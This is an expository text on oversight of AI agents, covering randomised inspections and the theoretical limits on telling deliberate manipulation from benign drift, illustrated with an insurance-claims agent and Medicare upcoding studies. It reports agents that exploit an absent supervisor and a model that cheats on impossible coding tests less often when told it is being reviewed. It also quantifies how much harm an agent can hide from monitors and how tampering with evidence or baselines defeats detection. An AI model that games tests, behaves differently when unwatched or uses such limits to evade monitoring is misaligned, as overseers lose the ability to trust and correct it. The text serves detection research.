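When an agent improves after an inspection, the overseer can test whether the improvement extends to work the agent expects nobody to check. An agent that has learned to handle complicated claims better should also improve on those it expects to go unchecked, while one that has only learned where the inspectors look should not. The test requires a way of measuring this work that the agent does not know about, such as a later audit of claims that seemed to have escaped inspection.

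Another of the gridworld games shows that a gap between watched and unwatched behaviour can arise without scheming. In the "absent supervisor" game, a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and stepping on it loses the agent 30 points, but only when the supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent, which maximised the reward that the designers gave them. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections as one remedy, because an agent that can't detect when it is being watched has a constant incentive to behave as if it were.

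*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) comes closer to an audit of unseen work on a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model worked on 60 programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant it had cheated. It cheated on 22. With an added sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on 8, and with a sentence saying that a person would review the work, it cheated on 6. It still solved the ordinary versions of the tasks about as often as before.

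A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests, with no mention of review, reduced the number of cheats to 1. The review notices may therefore have worked at least partly by indicating what the model's users wanted, rather than solely through the threat of being caught.

Ghosh then falsely told the model that one of its command shells was not recorded. A model that cheated less only because it expected to be seen might have moved its cheating there. The model cheated four times in this experiment, never in that shell. This is weak evidence that the improvement was not just a response to being watched, because even a model with an even chance of choosing that shell each time would avoid it all four times in about one experiment in sixteen. The evidence also depends on the model having believed the false claim, since a model that suspected a test would have had a reason to avoid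 the shell.

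## When is manipulation impossible to tell from drift?

Some manipulation escapes every test, however many inspections the overseer makes. Theorists have proved such limits for cases when the manipulation looks like acceptable drift, when its effect is small or the agent can alter its traces, and when the overseer has no model of normal behaviour and relies on someone else's forecasts. Each proof rests on assumptions, and an overseer who can make one of them false may avoid the limit.

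### Imitation

Suppose the overseer has chosen a class of benign drifts, meaning all the ways results may change without causing concern. For the insurance claims, the class might contain every steady failure rate up to 3%. The overseer wants a test whose false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ for every drift in the class.

Let $M$ be the distribution of everything the overseer observes when the agent is manipulating, and let $A$ be the event that the alarm sounds. If some benign drift $P_0$ in the class gives the observations the same distribution, then

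$$M(A) = P_0(A) \le \alpha.$$

An overseer's alarm depends only on the observations and possibly on random choices the overseer makes, so two processes with the same distribution of observations trigger it equally often. An agent that deliberately botches 3% of its claims at random will therefore trigger the alarm as often as an honest agent with a 3% failure rate, even if the overseer uses a better test or a longer record.

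The manipulation doesn't have to match any single drift. Suppose the overseer accepts any schedule of 2% weeks and 4% weeks, because workloads vary. An agent that picks one of the two rates by a private coin toss each week produces a mixture of such schedules. If schedule $P_i$ comes up with probability $w_i$, then

$$M(A) = \sum_i w_i\,P_i(A) \le \alpha,$$

because an average of numbers no larger than $\alpha$ is no larger than $\alpha$.

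Manipulation is hardest to tell from drift when the overseer counts a wide class of processes as benign. Suppose the overseer treats any sequence of outcomes as benign if it was fixed in advance. Then every process that ignores the overseer is a mixture of benign sequences, and no test can flag such a process more often than it raises false alarms, so the overseer can detect only processes that react to it.

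| What the overseer accepts as benign | What a test may still detect |
|---|---|
| One known, steady failure rate | Any lasting change in the rate |
| Any steady rate up to 3% | A rate above 3%, or an unsteady one |
| Any sequence fixed in advance | Only reactions to the overseer |
| Any process, including reactive ones | Nothing |

The randomisation test for carryover belongs in the third row, which is why it can't catch an agent that planned its conduct in advance.

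If the record includes every failure, an agent that imitates benign drift can cause no more failures than that drift would have caused, which the overseer had already agreed to accept. But this limit covers only what the overseer records. An agent that can tell which claims the overseer inspects may imitate a 3% failure rate on those and do anything with the rest.

The overseer can either shorten the list of acceptable drifts or observe more, for example by recording whether each claim was complicated. Shortening the list causes false alarms whenever a removed drift occurs naturally, and observing more fails if the agent can imitate the richer record too.

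Manipulation that closely resembles benign drift is almost as hard to detect as manipulation that matches it exactly. If a test's false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$, then by the definition of total variation distance, its probability of detecting manipulation is at most $\alpha$ plus the distance to the nearest benign drift. With 500 inspected claims, the distance between failure rates of 3% and 3.2% is about 0.10. A test that raises a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks when the failure rate is 3% will therefore detect a rate of 3.2% in at most about 11% of weeks.

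### Harm that grows with the square root of time

Even if the overseer knows the exact distribution of outcomes under normal behavior, a small enough shift can be indistinguishable from noise. The standard calculation assumes that outcomes follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that manipulation shifts the mean of each round's outcome by $\varepsilon$.

Each observation then contributes $\varepsilon^2/2$ to the KL divergence, so $n$ independent observations contribute $n\varepsilon^2/2$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance:

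$$\text{total variation} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{2}.$$

A shift of $\varepsilon = 0.2/\sqrt{n}$ per round keeps the distance at or below 0.1 and adds up to $n\varepsilon = 0.2\sqrt{n}$ over all rounds.

| Rounds | Shift per round | Cumulative shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 |

At this distance, the false alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 90%. The true sum is slightly higher, because Pinsker's inequality gives only a lower bound on it. The best possible test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the shift about 7.4% of the time, which is hardly better than the 5% achieved by sounding the alarm at random.

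The total harm that can stay hidden grows without limit, but only as the square root of the number of rounds $n$, so the harm per round has to shrink towards zero. A shift of fixed size is detected after a finite delay, because the evidence of it grows in proportion to $n$.

The same approximation works for the insurance claims. At a failure rate of 2%, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.14. Inspecting 500 claims a week gives 26,000 observations in a year, and a distance of 0.1 then allows the failure rate to rise by about 0.017 percentage points. Across the year's 520,000 claims, that is about 90 extra failures on top of the usual 10,400. Over four years, the extra failures total about 180. Inspecting every claim would reduce the one-year figure from 90 to about 20. The hidden harm is inversely proportional to the square root of the inspection rate, so the overseer has to inspect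 four times as many claims to halve it.

These figures apply when the overseer knows the baseline and inspections are a representative sample of the work. If the overseer has to estimate the baseline from an earlier record of the same length, the noise in the comparison grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and so does the shift that can go undetected. The calculation also counts all failures equally, although ninety a year may not matter to an insurer if they are small overpayments and could be a disaster in another line of work.

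Overseers can reduce the total manipulation that can go undetected by making each measurement more precise. Halving the standard deviation of the measurements halves that total, as would making four times as many inspections.

### When the agent can alter the evidence

In the calculation above, the agent's conduct shifts the outcomes, but the overseer sees them accurately. Researchers in security and digital forensics have studied the harder case, in which an opponent can also edit the evidence. For example, an analyst may want to know whether an image came from a camera or a scanner after someone has retouched it to mislead the analysis.

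Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, analyse this as a game between a defender and an attacker. One data source, $X$, represents normal conditions and another, $Y$, represents an anomaly. Both are memoryless, so each symbol is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, $P_X$ or $P_Y$. The defender sees a long sequence and has to decide whether it came from $X$, using only how often each symbol occurs and not the order. The attacker takes a sequence from $Y$ and changes some of its symbols so that the defender will accept it as normal, but may not exceed an average distortion of $L$ per symbol.

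The defender must also keep the false alarm rate below a limit that shrinks exponentially, at some rate $\lambda$, as the sequence gets longer. Under this constraint, the defender's best rule for long sequences, whatever the attacker does, is to accept a sequence as normal if the KL divergence between its observed frequencies and $P_X$ is below a threshold close to $\lambda$. The attacker's best response is to bring the frequencies as close to $P_X$ as the distortion limit allows.

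The indistinguishability region is the set of sources for which this attack defeats the defender. It is smallest when the defender accepts the slowest exponential decline in false alarms, with $\lambda$ close to zero, and then consists of every distribution $P$ for which

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P, P_X) \le L.$$

The earth mover distance (EMD) between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, if each is pictured as a pile of the same amount of earth. Work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Barni and Tondi call the EMD between $P_Y$ and $P_X$ the security margin. It is the largest distortion at which the defender can still reliably tell the two sources apart.

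For sources with two symbols, when each changed symbol counts as a distortion of 1, the margin is the difference between the sources' probabilities of producing a 1. If the normal source produces a 1 with probability 0.7 and the anomalous source with probability 0.3, the margin is 0.4. An attacker who may change 40% of the symbols can turn enough zeros into ones to raise the frequency of ones to 0.7, and no detector can then reveal the manipulation, however long the sequence.

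Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect. If each symbol from the 0.3 source flips with probability 0.4, the frequency of ones becomes 0.46, which a defender with enough data can easily tell from 0.7. So a test may withstand a lot of random corruption and still fail against a smaller amount of targeted corruption. An overseer who has tested a monitoring system only on noisy data knows little about how it will perform against an agent that can choose what to change.

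When there are more than two kinds of result, the security margin depends on how far apart the results are. Suppose inspectors grade claims as fine, slightly wrong or seriously wrong, and disguising a serious error as a fine claim takes twice as much distortion as moving a claim by one grade. Normally, 90% of claims are fine and 10% are slightly wrong. One bad agent's claims are 80% fine and 20% slightly wrong, and another's are 80% fine, 10% slightly wrong and 10% seriously wrong. Both agents are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from normal, but the security margin is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

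In the running example, the margin between failure rates of 2% and 4% is only 0.02. An agent that could disguise two claims in every hundred would be indistinguishable from normal after any number of inspections. Inspecting only complicated claims makes a careless agent much easier to detect, but it would not help here. If the failure rate on those claims has risen from 11% to 31%, the gap is twenty points, but they are only a tenth of the workload, so disguising two claims in every hundred overall would still hide it. Evidence that the agent can't edit would help, such as asking customers directly whether they received the right payment. That lowers $L$, and once $L$ is below the margin, more data helps the overseer again. A test that also used the order of the results would fall outside the theorem, and might find traces that don't show up in the frequencies.

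The margin stays the same when neither side knows the normal distribution and both have to learn it from the same sample. It shrinks if the attacker can tamper with the sample. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, let the attacker mix fake records into the baseline. The defender knows what share $\alpha$ of the baseline is fake, but not which records. For two-symbol sources with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the margin becomes

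$$|p-q| - \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

or zero if this is negative. For 0.3 and 0.7, a baseline with 10% fake records lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.29. At 28.6% it is zero, so the attacker no longer needs to touch the evidence under test. If the attacker can replace records of its choice instead of only adding some, the general formula puts this point at 20%.

If just under 2% of the baseline records are fake, that is enough to make failure rates of 2% and 4% impossible to tell apart. The defender has to allow that the fake records may be the ones that make the baseline look good. Overseers often use an AI agent's early months as the baseline, so the agent may have influenced the standard they judge it by.

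### Forecasters who know the test

Sometimes the overseer has no baseline, because the workload is new or changes too much for last year's record to be a guide. The overseer then depends on someone who claims to understand the workload. Suppose the developer announces each day how likely the next claim is to fail, and presents every change in the forecast as harmless drift in the workload. The overseer can check the forecasts against the results, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the workload can pass a very wide range of such checks.

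A forecaster can pass a simple check that compares the average forecast with the share of claims that failed, using only past forecasts and outcomes. It announces a failure probability of 1 when its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of failures, 0 when they add up to more, and 0.5 when the totals are equal.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
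| Result (1 = failure) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of forecasts minus failures | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The totals never differ by more than half a failure, whatever the results. So after 100 claims the averages agree to within 0.005, even though the forecasts are worthless.

A calibration test is harder to pass. It groups the claims by forecast and requires that a share near $p$ of the claims with forecasts near $p$ failed. The forecaster in the table would not pass, because only one of the three claims with a forecast of 1 failed. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can pass the calibration test on every sequence of results, without knowing how the results arise.

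Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass, with high probability, any test that reaches its verdict in a finite time and is unlikely to reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Designing a better test of this kind therefore won't help. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to tests that can go on using new data indefinitely. If a test passes truthful forecasters at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the results, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with any probability below 95%, on every sequence of results.

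The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature chooses a sequence of results, and the forecaster chooses a theory, which is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history. Both may randomise. The forecaster scores 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing.

1. Suppose nature has to move first and reveal the probabilities with which it will choose its sequence. The forecaster can announce exactly those probabilities. They are then the truth, so the forecaster passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate at which the test rejects truthful forecasters.
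2. The minimax theorem applies to games like this one, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that a player who may randomise does as well moving first as moving second.
3. So the forecaster has a random way of choosing a theory that passes with probability of almost $1-\varepsilon$, even if nature sees the odds and picks the worst possible sequence.

In symbols, with $\zeta$ for the forecaster's random choice of theory, $s$ for a sequence of results, $P$ for nature's probabilities and $f$ for a single theory,

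$$\max_{\zeta}\,\min_{s}\,\Pr(\text{pass}) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\max_{f}\,\Pr(\text{pass}) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

Olszewski and Sandroni meet the technical conditions of the minimax theorem by limiting the forecaster to a finite set of forecasts in each period. This limit reduces the forecaster's probability of passing the test by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small. The proof shows that a successful strategy exists but does not construct one.

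Pomatto (2021) gives a simple example in *Testable forecasts*. A test compares a forecaster's theory with a benchmark, here a fair coin, over ten periods. The forecaster passes if the results were more likely under the theory than under the benchmark. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible histories a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one history at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others 1/1,023. This theory beats the benchmark on every history except the excluded one, so the forecaster fails only once in 1,024 times.

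A forecaster can pass such a test by strategy while its forecasts stay far from the true probabilities indefinitely. So if a developer knew the test and could have announced anything, a good score gives an overseer who relies on the developer's account of a changing workload no evidence that the developer knows how it is changing.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the test rarely rejects a truthful forecaster, whatever process generates the results. Second, the test uses only the results and the forecasts made along the way, not what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. Third, the forecaster knows the test, or at least the probability that the tester will pick each possible test. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to practically any test of period-by-period forecasts that anyone could write down, even one that gives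 a verdict only after infinitely many periods.

### Ways round the theorem

The second assumption fails if the tester demands the whole theory at the start. A theory includes forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as the chance of rain on Thursday if it rains on Wednesday, and a test can use them to reject the theory before Wednesday comes. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) showed that some test of this kind can't be passed by strategy, but their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, an additional axiom of set theory. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test explicitly without that axiom.

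This helps the tester only modestly. Any strategy an ignorant forecaster uses is sure to fail on almost all sequences, in a topological sense, but those sequences may still be very improbable. Given any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can be almost certain to pass if the results come from one of them. Olszewski and Sandroni say they don't claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster.

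The tester can also give up the first assumption and reject some theories outright. Pomatto works out which restrictions make testing possible. Suppose everyone agrees that the true process belongs to a certain class. An observer who knows only this could put a prior over the class and forecast with the resulting average. The class is testable if and only if some prior makes that average almost as far as possible, in total variation distance, from every process in the class.

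The forecaster passes the test if the results were more likely under the announced process than under the observer's average. Because the two are far apart, a truthful forecaster nearly always passes. If the results came from the average, almost any announcement would fail. The average is a mixture of processes in the class, so each strategy must nearly always fail on at least one of those processes.

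The class has to be rich enough that a random guess has almost no chance of being right. Suppose it contains a hundred processes, any two of which can be told apart with certainty from a long record. A forecaster who knows nothing can pick one at random and will be right one time in a hundred. If the class contains two processes, the guess will be right half the time.

Several familiar classes pass. One is the class of Markov processes, in which the probability of the next result depends only on the current one. Others fail, including two that an overseer might well use to describe benign drift:

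- *A band.* Suppose the overseer accepts any process in which each claim's chance of failure stays between 1% and 5%, however it moves within that range. Olszewski and Sandroni show that their theorem still holds for classes like this, so an ignorant forecaster can still pass.
- *Closeness to a baseline.* Suppose the overseer accepts any process whose KL divergence from a baseline, over the entire record, stays below some limit. Pomatto proves that this class is never testable if it includes the baseline.

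Both failures come from mixtures, as they did for imitation. Averaging processes within the band gives another process within the band, which the forecaster can announce. An average of processes close to a baseline is also close to that baseline, so the observer's average can't get far enough away from it. The theorem does not extend to a class in which every forecast must be clearly high or clearly low, because averages can fall in the middle, outside the class.

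The amount of data also matters. A process is *exchangeable* if the order of its results doesn't affect their probability. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for such processes that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, but the test needs an infinite record. With finite data, the impossibility result holds for exchangeable processes too.

The simplest restrictions can make the forecaster unnecessary. If the overseer knows that failures are independent and have a constant rate, a long record is enough to estimate the rate. Restrictions are most useful when they let the overseer detect a guess but not work out the answer alone.

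A tester with two forecasters can compare them. In 2008, Al-Najjar and Weinstein studied comparisons based on how likely the results were under each forecaster's announcements, assuming that at least one forecaster is informed. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), they found that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the ignorant one's forecasts are close to the informed one's. In the second case, picking the wrong forecaster does little harm because the two give nearly the same advice. But if both are ignorant, the assumption fails, and the one with the better score may still know nothing.

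The minimax proof also ignores how hard the winning strategy is to compute. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally difficult problems. The paper's 2006 draft identifies these problems as PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, but nobody has proved it. Ordinary calibration tests lack this protection because fast algorithms exist for passing them. An overseer who relied on difficulty alone would also have to be confident about the computing resources and algorithms available to the other side.

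### Secret tests and public odds

The remaining assumption is that the forecaster knows the test. This still holds if the tester picks a test at random from a set the forecaster knows, because the random choice amounts to a single randomised test. Each test in the set rarely rejects the truth, so the randomised test rarely does either. The theorem therefore applies again, and the forecaster can prepare for the set as a whole.

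The tester has to keep secret the probability of choosing each test, as well as which test was chosen. Olszewski and Sandroni show that every forecasting strategy is almost certain to fail some test on some sequence of results, even if the tests need to accept truthful forecasters only half the time. But this protects the tester only as long as the forecaster doesn't guess how the tester chooses.

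This is compatible with the inspection experiments, in which the overseer's coin was useful although everyone knew it was fair. The tests differ in what they accept as benign. The forecasting theorems apply to a tester who accepts a truthful account of any process. In the inspection experiments, the overseer treats only outcomes that don't depend on the coin as benign, which gives the test something to reject. The agent also can't plan around the tosses, because it doesn't learn the result of a toss before the week begins.

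Overseers can therefore detect manipulation only by narrowing what counts as benign, by using information the system lacks, or, often, by doing both. But a narrower definition can also flag harmless behaviour. The inspection test flags an agent that is careful only when it expects to be watched, but it also flags one that learns from corrections as intended.

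## What do incentives and comparisons between agents reveal?

An overseer who can't tell manipulation from drift in one agent's record can ask what the agent stands to gain and compare it with other agents. Strategic classification is the study of how people or organisations change what they report to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes this as a game in which "Jury" designs a rule for classifying applicants and "Contestant" then alters its attributes to get a favourable result, at a cost that depends on the alteration.

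### Exaggerating for a payout

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to US health insurance. The government pays private insurers more for sicker enrollees and relies on the insurers to report the diagnoses. Some report unwarranted diagnoses, an illegal practice called upcoding that, according to the paper, costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

In their model, a share $d_p^*$ of insurer $p$'s enrollees really have some condition. The insurer chooses the share to report by weighing the payout $R$ against the cost $c$ of exaggerating:

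$$\Delta_p = \arg\max_{d}\; R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d_p^*).$$

The higher the gaming deterrence parameter $\lambda_p$, the more exaggeration costs the insurer and the less the insurer exaggerates. An auditor looking for the worst offenders therefore wants the insurers with the lowest $\lambda_p$.

Chang and colleagues prove that one insurer's reports can't reveal its $\lambda$, because the auditor doesn't know the true rate. The reports only set a minimum:

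$$\lambda_p \ge \frac{R'(\Delta_p)}{c'(\Delta_p)},$$

where the primes denote rates of change. The minimum applies if the true rate is zero and every reported diagnosis is false. As the true rate approaches the reported one, $\lambda$ goes to infinity, so the same reports could also come from an insurer that hardly exaggerates at all. This is the imitation argument in another form.

In the example, the payout equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then exaggerates by $1/(2\lambda)$, and the minimum is $1/(2\Delta)$.

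| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence parameter λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Exaggeration | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Reported rate | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Minimum for λ, from the report alone | 5 | 3.66 |

The minimums rank the plans in the wrong order, so an auditor who relied on them would investigate Plan 2, which has the sicker enrollees, before Plan 1, which exaggerates three times as much.

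### What another agent would have reported

The auditor can correct the order by asking what each plan would have reported about the other's enrollees. For Plan 1's enrollees, Plan 1 reported 0.10 and Plan 2 would have reported 0.067. For Plan 2's enrollees, Plan 1 would have reported 0.17 and Plan 2 reported 0.137. Plan 1's rate is higher in both cases. Chang and colleagues prove that this comparison always works in their model, because the agent with the lower $\lambda$ reports the higher rate on the same cases.

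Nobody observes what Plan 2 would have said about Plan 1's enrollees, so the auditor has to estimate it from how Plan 2 reports on similar people. Chang and colleagues treat the choice of plan like a treatment in a medical study and use standard methods for estimating treatment effects. The ranking needs only the sign of each difference, so moderate errors do no harm unless two plans are close together. It does depend on several assumptions:

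- All agents face the same payout and the same cost function, and differ only in $\lambda$.
- The payout rises with the reported rate, at a steady or slowing pace, while the cost of exaggeration rises ever faster.
- There is no hidden confounding. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, which plan someone joined has nothing to do with how a plan would report on them.
- The plans overlap, so that every kind of person could have joined any of them.
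- Agents never report less than the truth, and any gap between the report and the truth is due to gaming.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data built to satisfy the causal assumptions. Each dataset had 20 agents with 500 cases each, and the task was to find the five worst offenders. With strong confounding, the agents most prone to gaming had the lowest true rates, so their exaggerated reports didn't stand out. Seven audits guided by one of the causal methods there caught 86% of the worst five on average. A method that looks for outliers caught 52%, and seven random audits would catch 35%. Ranking agents by reported rate alone did worse than choosing at random when confounding was strongest. Without confounding, the causal method had no advantage over the outlier method.

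Their test on real data is much less informative. Claims data from private insurers weren't widely available, so they used data on 37,893 people covered directly by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and treated each state as an "agent". They ranked the states by diabetes diagnoses in 2019, adjusting for people's demographics and earlier diagnoses. They had no record of actual gaming to check the ranking against, so they compared it with 104 statistics about the states' healthcare systems.

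Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with the prevalence of for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of driving upcoding. But the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.29, and only one of the five was significant at the 5% level. Among 104 unrelated statistics, about five would reach that level by chance. States also don't decide what to diagnose, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in quality of care could explain the ranking.

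### Responses without deception

The last assumption on the list, that every gap comes from gaming, is hard to defend because a decision can change the data without anyone exaggerating. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an influential economic forecast changes the activity it forecasts. The purpose of a prediction may even be to prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical prediction that lets doctors prevent the illness.

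The failure rate in the insurance office could move in the same way if the overseer published a forecast of each week's rate and staff prepared the agent's files more carefully when the forecast was bad. In this example, the rate would be 6% if the forecast were zero, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers it by half a point. If the overseer first forecasts 6% and then always forecasts the previous week's rate, the rates over the first four weeks are 3%, 4.5%, 3.75% and 4.1%, and they eventually settle at 4%. A change detector might well raise an alarm during the early swings, although the agent has done nothing differently.

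A forecast of 4% is the best forecast for the conditions it creates. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls such a forecast "performatively stable", a term from earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues. Once the office reaches this forecast, the failure rate is steady even though it still depends on the forecast. A steady record is therefore no evidence that outcomes are independent of the overseer.

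Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift "performative" if a model's predictions cause it and "intrinsic" if it has any other cause. Ordinary change detectors can't tell the two apart, so the team designed a test that can. The test replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern, such as approving one band of applicants and refusing the next, and at regular intervals swaps which bands are approved and which are refused. If approvals attract similar applicants, the mix of applicants should shift after each swap.

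In simulations of the opposite effect, where predictions drive similar cases away, the test detected the two strongest effects in at least 94% of runs, a weaker one in half of them and the weakest in only 4%. It also raised a false alarm in 10% of runs with no effect. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate was as high as 20%, although the nominal significance level was 1%. The swaps follow a fixed schedule instead of being random, so natural changes that happen to follow the same schedule can look like a reaction. The test also requires the overseer to make some wrong decisions on purpose, and it found nothing in a dataset where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent.

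Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, extend the idea from single predictions to policies, which are rules for acting over time. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. A problem has "endogenous non-stationarity" if other parties' adaptations to a policy $\pi$ change these probabilities,

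$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a) \ne P(s'\mid s,a),$$

or change the rewards. Seasonal variation is exogenous, because it would happen under any policy.

In one scenario from Trivedi and colleagues, radiologists work with an AI system. Junior doctors learn to spot what the system detects, while senior doctors lose practice and catch fewer of its errors. The system then learns from the doctors' confirmations. Everyone acts in good faith, yet the data change because of the system. But they also apply the same analysis to a model that cooperates when evaluated and pursues other aims afterwards. As with the carryover test, finding endogenous non-stationarity doesn't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

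They also describe a "self-undermining" property, where changes that improve a policy on past data make it worse in use because others adapt to it. If an overseer found that failed claims often had short explanations, and inspected claims with short explanations more heavily, explanations might soon get longer while the number of failures stayed the same. Staff with no wish to hide anything could cause this by asking the agent for fuller explanations.

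### Gaming and improvement

Longer explanations are harmless but useless if they don't affect whether the claim is right. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses this kind of causal question to distinguish gaming from improvement, and proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a causal problem. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) describes gaming in public programmes, where an applicant can become eligible without becoming a better candidate.

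*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a decision-maker uses only features that cause the outcome. Other features may predict the outcome in past data because they share a hidden cause with it. Changing these "spurious" features improves an agent's score but not its outcome.

The number of checks that the claims agent runs could be a causal feature. Suppose an easy claim needs two checks to be right and a hard one needs four, but the overseer can't see which claims are hard. If the overseer accepts only claims with at least four checks, every accepted claim is right. At first, this rule rejects some easy claims that the agent got right with two or three checks. But if the agent is willing to run up to two more checks to get a claim accepted, it will bring every claim with two or three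 checks up to four. The claims still rejected have at most one check and are therefore wrong, so the rule no longer makes mistakes.

Góis and colleagues prove this for a general class of problems. If the hidden factor matters only within a limited range, and agents are willing to make enough effort to leave that range, some rule based only on causal features makes no errors after agents adapt, even if they later become willing to make more effort. In their simulations, a rule that also used a spurious feature performed badly when agents tried harder than the designer had expected.

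When outcomes are partly random, no rule can make perfect decisions. Góis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from the best causal rule fitted to past data, and show that rules using spurious features have no such limit. The limit exists because agents can change how often claims get a given number of checks, but not how the checks affect a claim. These results assume that the decision-maker already knows which features are causal.

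They also assume that agents really change the features, while an AI agent might simply report four checks without running them. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, show how to estimate the share of false reports from their consequences. A real check prevents later corrections, and a false report of one doesn't. If the effect is the same for every claim,

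$$\text{share of false reports} = \frac{\text{true effect} - \text{apparent effect}}{\text{true effect}}.$$

For example, trusted records might show that full checks lower the rate of later corrections by ten percentage points. If the rate is only seven points lower among claims the agent reports as checked, 30% of those reports are false. The general formula allows the effect to vary by type of claim.

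The estimate requires data from a setting where the agent had no reason to misreport, and a consequence that the agent can't also falsify. It assumes that the true effect is the same in both settings, that there is no hidden confounding, and that the agent always reports the checks it does run.

Zapzalka and colleagues applied the method to people who moved from direct Medicare coverage to a private insurer, using death within the year as the consequence. They looked at two categories of diagnosis that raise payments to insurers and two that don't. The estimated misreporting rate was significantly above zero for both categories that raise payments and indistinguishable from zero for the other two. For one of the categories that raise payments, they also estimated a rate for each of five insurers, and two of those rates were significantly different from zero.

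These results are more convincing than the ranking of states because they compare the same insurers with and without an incentive, using diagnoses that raise payments and diagnoses that don't. There could still be an innocent explanation, because insurers may screen harder for conditions that raise payments and so find milder cases. Those diagnoses would be real, but they would predict death less strongly, so the formula would count some of them as false.

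### Comparing AI models on the same cases

Comparing agents is in one respect easier with AI systems than with insurers, because an overseer can give the same claims to several models, or to several versions of one model, and observe what each does. The overseer then does not have to estimate how one agent would have handled another's cases, so hidden confounding and lack of overlap are no longer problems.

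Comparing versions of the agent could help explain why the failure rate doubled from 2% to 4%. If the overseer has kept the earlier version, they can run it on the new claims. If it also fails on 4% of them, the claims have probably become harder. If it fails on only 2%, something about the agent has changed, whether through an update, ordinary learning or strategy. The comparison is informative only if both versions behave during the test as they do in ordinary work.

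Comparing old cases with new ones is riskier. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) took an existing method for estimating how much text is AI-generated, trained it on scientific abstracts from 2010, and applied it to abstracts from 2020. It attributed 15.1% of the sentences to AI, although the true share must have been close to zero. Human writing had drifted since 2010, and the method counted that drift as AI use.

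Even on identical cases, a ranking has limits. Suppose the agent gets extra credit for complicated claims and does the labelling itself. Three versions process the same claims and label 13%, 15% and 18% of them as complicated. The ranking is the same whatever the truth is, but its meaning changes:

| True share of complicated claims | Version A (13%) | Version B (15%) | Version C (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
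| 10% | 3 points too high | 5 points too high | 8 points too high |
| 15% | 2 points too low | correct | 3 points too high |
| 18% | 5 points too low | 3 points too low | correct |

Chang and colleagues assume that agents never under-report, which rules out the last two rows. The true share would then be at most 13%, and Version C would be exaggerating by at least five percentage points. But the comparison alone does not establish this. Their model treats every agent with a finite $\lambda$ as gaming at least slightly, because the first bit of exaggeration carries almost no penalty. AI models also differ in skill, and Version C may be better at recognising complications.

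Comparing models doesn't reveal a tendency they all share. If the true share is 10% and three versions each exaggerate it by five percentage points, they produce the same labels as three honest versions would if the true share were 15%. This is a realistic worry because versions of one model share much of their training. Models from different developers may also be alike. Ren and colleagues base their detection method on the fact that texts written by language models resemble one another, though similar style doesn't imply similar motives.

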